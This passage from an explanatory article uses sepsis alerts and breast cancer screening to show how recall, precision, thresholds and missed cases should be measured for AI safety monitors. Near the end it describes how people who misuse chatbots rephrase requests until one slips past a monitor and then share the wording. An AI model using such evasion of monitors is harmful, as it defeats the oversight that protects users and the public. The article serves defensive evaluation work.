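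The fifth row matters because the model's early scores are unreliable until a blood count comes back. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the scores, but these patients had sepsis and got no usable warning from the model. At Michigan, counting them as misses lowers recall from 60% to 42%. Doctors may well have spotted many of them without the model's help.

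These figures also omit some misses. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so it excluded patients whose sepsis nobody treated, the ones an alarm could have helped most.

The number of false alarms also depends on what staff use the alerts for. Staff would need to evaluate 4 to 8 alerts to find one patient with sepsis over a whole hospital stay, but 21 to 35 to find one who would develop it within 12 hours. The alerts could suit a watchlist covering the whole stay, but staff would struggle to sustain an urgent bedside response to every one.

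### A thousand women invited for breast screening

In Norway's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) and score each breast from 1 to 5. If either gives a score of 2 or more, colleagues discuss the images at a meeting and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. Screening staff refer to calling a woman back as "recall", which is unrelated to recall as the share of cases caught.

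*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* gives the rates for 2024. The biopsy rate below is an older one for Norwegian counties, from *Evaluation of breast cancer screening indicators in the female population*:

| Step | Women, of 1,000 invited | Share of them diagnosed with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Attend and have mammograms | 770 | 0.6% |
| Discussed at a meeting | 55 | 9% |
| Called back for more tests | 25 | 20% |
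| Have a biopsy | about 11 | about 45% |
| Diagnosed with cancer | 5 | 100% |

England's figures are similar. In 2024/25, 70.6% of the women invited attended, and the programme found 9 cancers per 1,000 women screened (NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026)). NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reports that in 2023/24 services referred 68,664 women for further checks and found 16,677 cancers, a precision of 24%. These rates imply that of 1,000 women invited, 706 attend, about 25 go for further checks and about 6 have cancer.

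Three out of four women called back by England's breast screening programme don't have cancer. The programme accepts this because the next step is fairly mild. Most of these women have another mammogram, an ultrasound scan or a needle biopsy, and then return to routine screening. The programme sets stricter limits for more invasive procedures. Under the *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards*, a service may call back almost 9% of women after a first screen, but fewer than 1.5 in 1,000 should have surgery to remove tissue that turns out to be harmless.

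False alarms still cause anxiety and make some women less likely to attend again, according to *The dilemma of recalling well-circumscribed masses in a screening population*. They also add up over repeated screens. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that US services call back 10% to 12% of women per round, and that nearly half of women screened there have at least one false alarm within ten years. Norway calls back far fewer, and *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening* estimates 14,700 false alarms per 100,000 women over two decades.

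### Who decides how many women to call back

Radiologists decide each case, but in England the programme sets limits for every screening service:

| | First screen | Later screens |
|---|---|---|
| Women called back, acceptable level | under 9% | under 4% |
| Women called back, target | under 7% | under 3% |
| Precision, acceptable level | at least 8% | at least 24% |
| Precision, target | at least 12% | at least 33% |

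At a first screen, radiologists have no earlier images for comparison, which probably explains why the programme allows more false alarms at that stage. At a precision of 8%, it calls back 11 or 12 healthy women for each cancer it finds, compared with about 3 at 24%.

*Breast screening supporting information* explains that the programme based these limits on what its own services achieved between 2016 and 2019, and lowered the call-back limit for later screens from 7% to 4%. Nobody derived the limits from an explicit estimate of how bad a missed cancer is. Limits based on past performance can identify services that are out of line with the others, but they can't show whether all the services call back too many women or too few.

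The guidance also tells services not to judge by precision alone, because very high precision may mean that radiologists are calling back only women with obvious cancers and missing smaller ones. Services should therefore also check how many cancers appear between screens. RoboBrain, the robotics model whose four flags were all correct, would have scored very well on precision despite missing a large share of dangerous cases.

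Precision across all the women called back is also a poor guide to moving the threshold, because women near the threshold are less likely than the average to have cancer. In the Netherlands, just over half of the women called back in 2019 had only a low-suspicion abnormality, and 10% of that group had cancer. A programme that stopped calling them back would avoid nine false alarms for each cancer it missed. The threshold rule from the air traffic section applies to this marginal trade, so the Dutch programme has to decide whether finding one of these cancers is worth nine false alarms.

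### When a correct flag does harm

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and the patient may have surgery, radiotherapy or drugs for a disease that would not have harmed her. The current NHS leaflet, *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, describes overdiagnosis as the main risk of screening. Cancer Research UK's *Some women still don't understand overdiagnosis risk in breast screening* (2014) gave a figure of around three women overdiagnosed for each life saved.

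Overdiagnosis can't show up in recall or precision because a biopsy confirms that the cancer is real, so each case counts as a success. Suppose a looser threshold finds ten more cancers, three of which would never have caused harm. Recall and net benefit both count all ten as successes. A better calculation would count seven as successes and the other three as especially harmful false alarms.

Doctors can't yet tell which cancers are harmless. About a fifth of the cancers that England's services found in 2023/24 were non-invasive, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some experts consider finding them overdiagnosis, while others point out that they can become invasive. According to the NHS standards, there is no firm evidence that detecting them saves lives, but services should find as many as possible until better evidence arrives. Each woman gets the leaflet and can choose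 not to attend.

AI monitors have a milder version of the problem. Flagging a joke about men may match the test labels, but blocking the joke prevents no harm.

### Cancers found between screens

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a woman gets an all-clear and before her next screen. A programme can use these cancers to count some of its misses without retesting everybody. England's official guidance, *Breast screening*, estimates about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, alongside the 9 that screening finds.

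Nine out of 12 is a recall of 75%, but many interval cancers weren't visible at the time. Radiologists who went back to the earlier mammograms found nothing in about 80% of cases. In 13%, the signs were so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and in 7%, most readers would have caught the cancer. The recall figure depends on which of these count as misses:

| What counts as a miss | Misses per 1,000 screened | Recall |
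|---|---|---|
| Every interval cancer | 3.0 | 75% |
| Cancers with any visible sign on the earlier mammogram | 0.6 | 94% |
| Cancers that most readers would have caught | 0.2 | 98% |

The 98% measures how well radiologists read the images. A woman deciding whether to ignore a lump after an all-clear needs the 75%, which measures how well screening protects the women who attend. The split also depends on who does the review. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that Swiss radiologists found visible signs in 31% of 119 interval cancers, compared with 20% in England.

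Recall also falls as the follow-up gets longer. England screens women every three years and sets a maximum interval cancer rate for each year. A service exactly at those limits that found 9 cancers per 1,000 would have these results:

| Follow-up after the screen | Interval cancers per 1,000 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.65 | 93% |
| 2 years | 2.05 | 81% |
| 3 years | 3.70 | 71% |

A country that screens every two years will therefore seem to have better recall than England even if its radiologists are no more skilled. A monitor's measured recall can also depend on how long evaluators keep counting misses, because complaints and investigations may reveal a missed incident only months later.

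Counts of interval cancers leave out some misses. If a radiologist overlooks a small tumour that causes no symptoms before the next screen, the programme may find it at that screen and record a success. These recall figures also exclude women who don't attend. If those women have cancer as often as the women who do attend, England's programme finds only about 53% of the cancers among the women it invites (70.6% of 75%).

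### The MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening whose main measure was interval cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored the images from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

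The table adds detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and call-back rates from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion* summarizes:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
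| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Women called back (interim) | 2.2% | 2.0% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The researchers wanted to show that this saving would not cause many more misses, and decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal, but the drop could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 12% drop, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as this one had.

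The rise in recall is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it is hard to interpret. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours. Yet about 7.95 tumours per 1,000 women were diagnosed in the AI group, at screening or between screenings, compared with 6.76 in the standard group. Unless chance explains the difference, the standard group must have had other tumours that radiologists missed and that caused no symptoms during the follow-up. The recall figure excludes these tumours. If the standard group also had 7.95 cancers per 1,000, its recall was 63%, not 73.8%.

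Some of the extra cancers in the AI group may be overdiagnosis. The European panel thinks most of them are a genuine benefit, because they were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening round could help settle the question, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if AI support mainly found dangerous ones earlier.

Better software won't necessarily reduce interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at screening, the share was 44.5%, down from 45.0%. A test that used only screen-detected cancers would have shown the miss rate halving,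 even though the newer version did no better on interval cancers. Measured miss rates depend on how hard the test cases are, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in November 2026.

### What operators of AI monitors can borrow

An operator should decide what will happen after a flag before choosing the threshold, because the response determines how much harm a false alarm does. England's *Breast screening care pathway* lays out each step from the mammogram to treatment, and inconclusive final results are exceptional. The sepsis model gave hospitals a score, and they had to work out who should respond and how fast. For a chatbot, a threshold that is sensible when a flag leads to a private review may be far too loose when it leads to a suspended account.

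The threshold also has to be set on data from the population where the monitor will be used. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second Epic model needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer than 60%, perhaps far fewer, and the drop in alerts might have looked like an improvement. Karne's tests showed that AI developers take the same risk when they set a threshold on one collection of conversations and use it on another.

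The number of flags also has to match what people can review properly. In the earlier example of a million conversations, threshold A has higher recall than threshold B. But if reviewers had time for only 1,000 flags and read them in random order, they would find about 9 harmful conversations with A and 57 with B. An operator can rank the flags, or save reviewers' time elsewhere, as AI support did for the Swedish radiologists. Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts for the same patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that silencing them for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

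Someone also has to follow up the cases that the monitor didn't flag. When an interval cancer appears in England, at least two reviewers independently read the old mammograms before they see the images that led to the diagnosis. This limits hindsight bias, since a faint shadow looks obvious to someone who knows where the tumour is. A company investigating a missed incident could do the same by mixing the incident's transcript with ordinary ones and asking reviewers which they would have flagged.

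A screening program can look for its misses instead of waiting for them to surface. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that uses AI to choose women for an MRI scan, which can reveal cancers that a mammogram doesn't show. An AI company could likewise run its slowest and most thorough check on part of the traffic that its usual monitor passed, including anything that the first stage of a search rejected.

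Operators should recheck the threshold when prevalence changes. If cancer became half as common among the women England screens, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall from 24% to about 14%. England's screening programme has already raised by 20% the number of invasive cancers it expects services to find, because breast cancer had become more common since it set the original figures in 1993.

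Recalculating precision for the new prevalence may not be enough, because the mix of cases often changes too. In the test of Epic's second model, Michigan's precision was about half of Emory's, even though sepsis was slightly more common at Michigan, which by itself should have given Michigan the higher precision. The cause was Michigan's false positive rate, which was nearly three times as high as Emory's. Michigan's patients were more complex, and sepsis is probably easier to rule out in healthier patients.

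### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Tumours don't adapt to screening, so a radiologist who overlooks a certain kind of shadow this year will probably overlook it about as often next year. Past interval cancers are therefore a fair guide to future misses. People who misuse a chatbot, however, can try different wordings until one gets past the monitor, then share it. The monitor's recall can then fall sharply even if the monitor hasn't changed, and last year's figure may be far too high. Operators facing determined attackers need to measure recall more often, using new attacks.

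Medicine also has a better reference standard, at least for cancer. A biopsy settles most cases within weeks, although it can't identify overdiagnosis. There is no comparable test for whether a conversation is a plan for violence or fiction. Sepsis is the closer comparison, since the choice of definition helped move the same model's AUROC from about 0.8 to 0.63. Alerts can also influence the labels. A doctor who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis in the 2026 study. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the model look more accurate than it is. An AI company has the same problem if its reviewers see the monitor's score before deciding whether a conversation was harmful.

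The most important difference between cancer screening and AI safety evaluation may be how much harm a single miss can do. A missed cancer harms one patient and her family, so a screening programme that raises recall from 75% to 80% can expect roughly proportionate benefits. A single AI failure could harm thousands of people. Suppose a monitor faces 1,000 harmful cases, and 999 of them would each harm one person while the other would harm 10,000. If the monitor misses only that one, its recall is 99.9%, but it prevents only about 9% of the harm.

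The medical methods should transfer best where these differences are small. A chatbot user who shows signs of suicidal thinking usually isn't trying to evade a detector, and a miss mainly endangers that one person. Such conversations are also common enough for an operator to collect misses and learn from them, as breast screening does. For rare attacks by someone studying the monitor, an operator could copy every procedure in the NHS standards and still have little idea of the monitor's recall.
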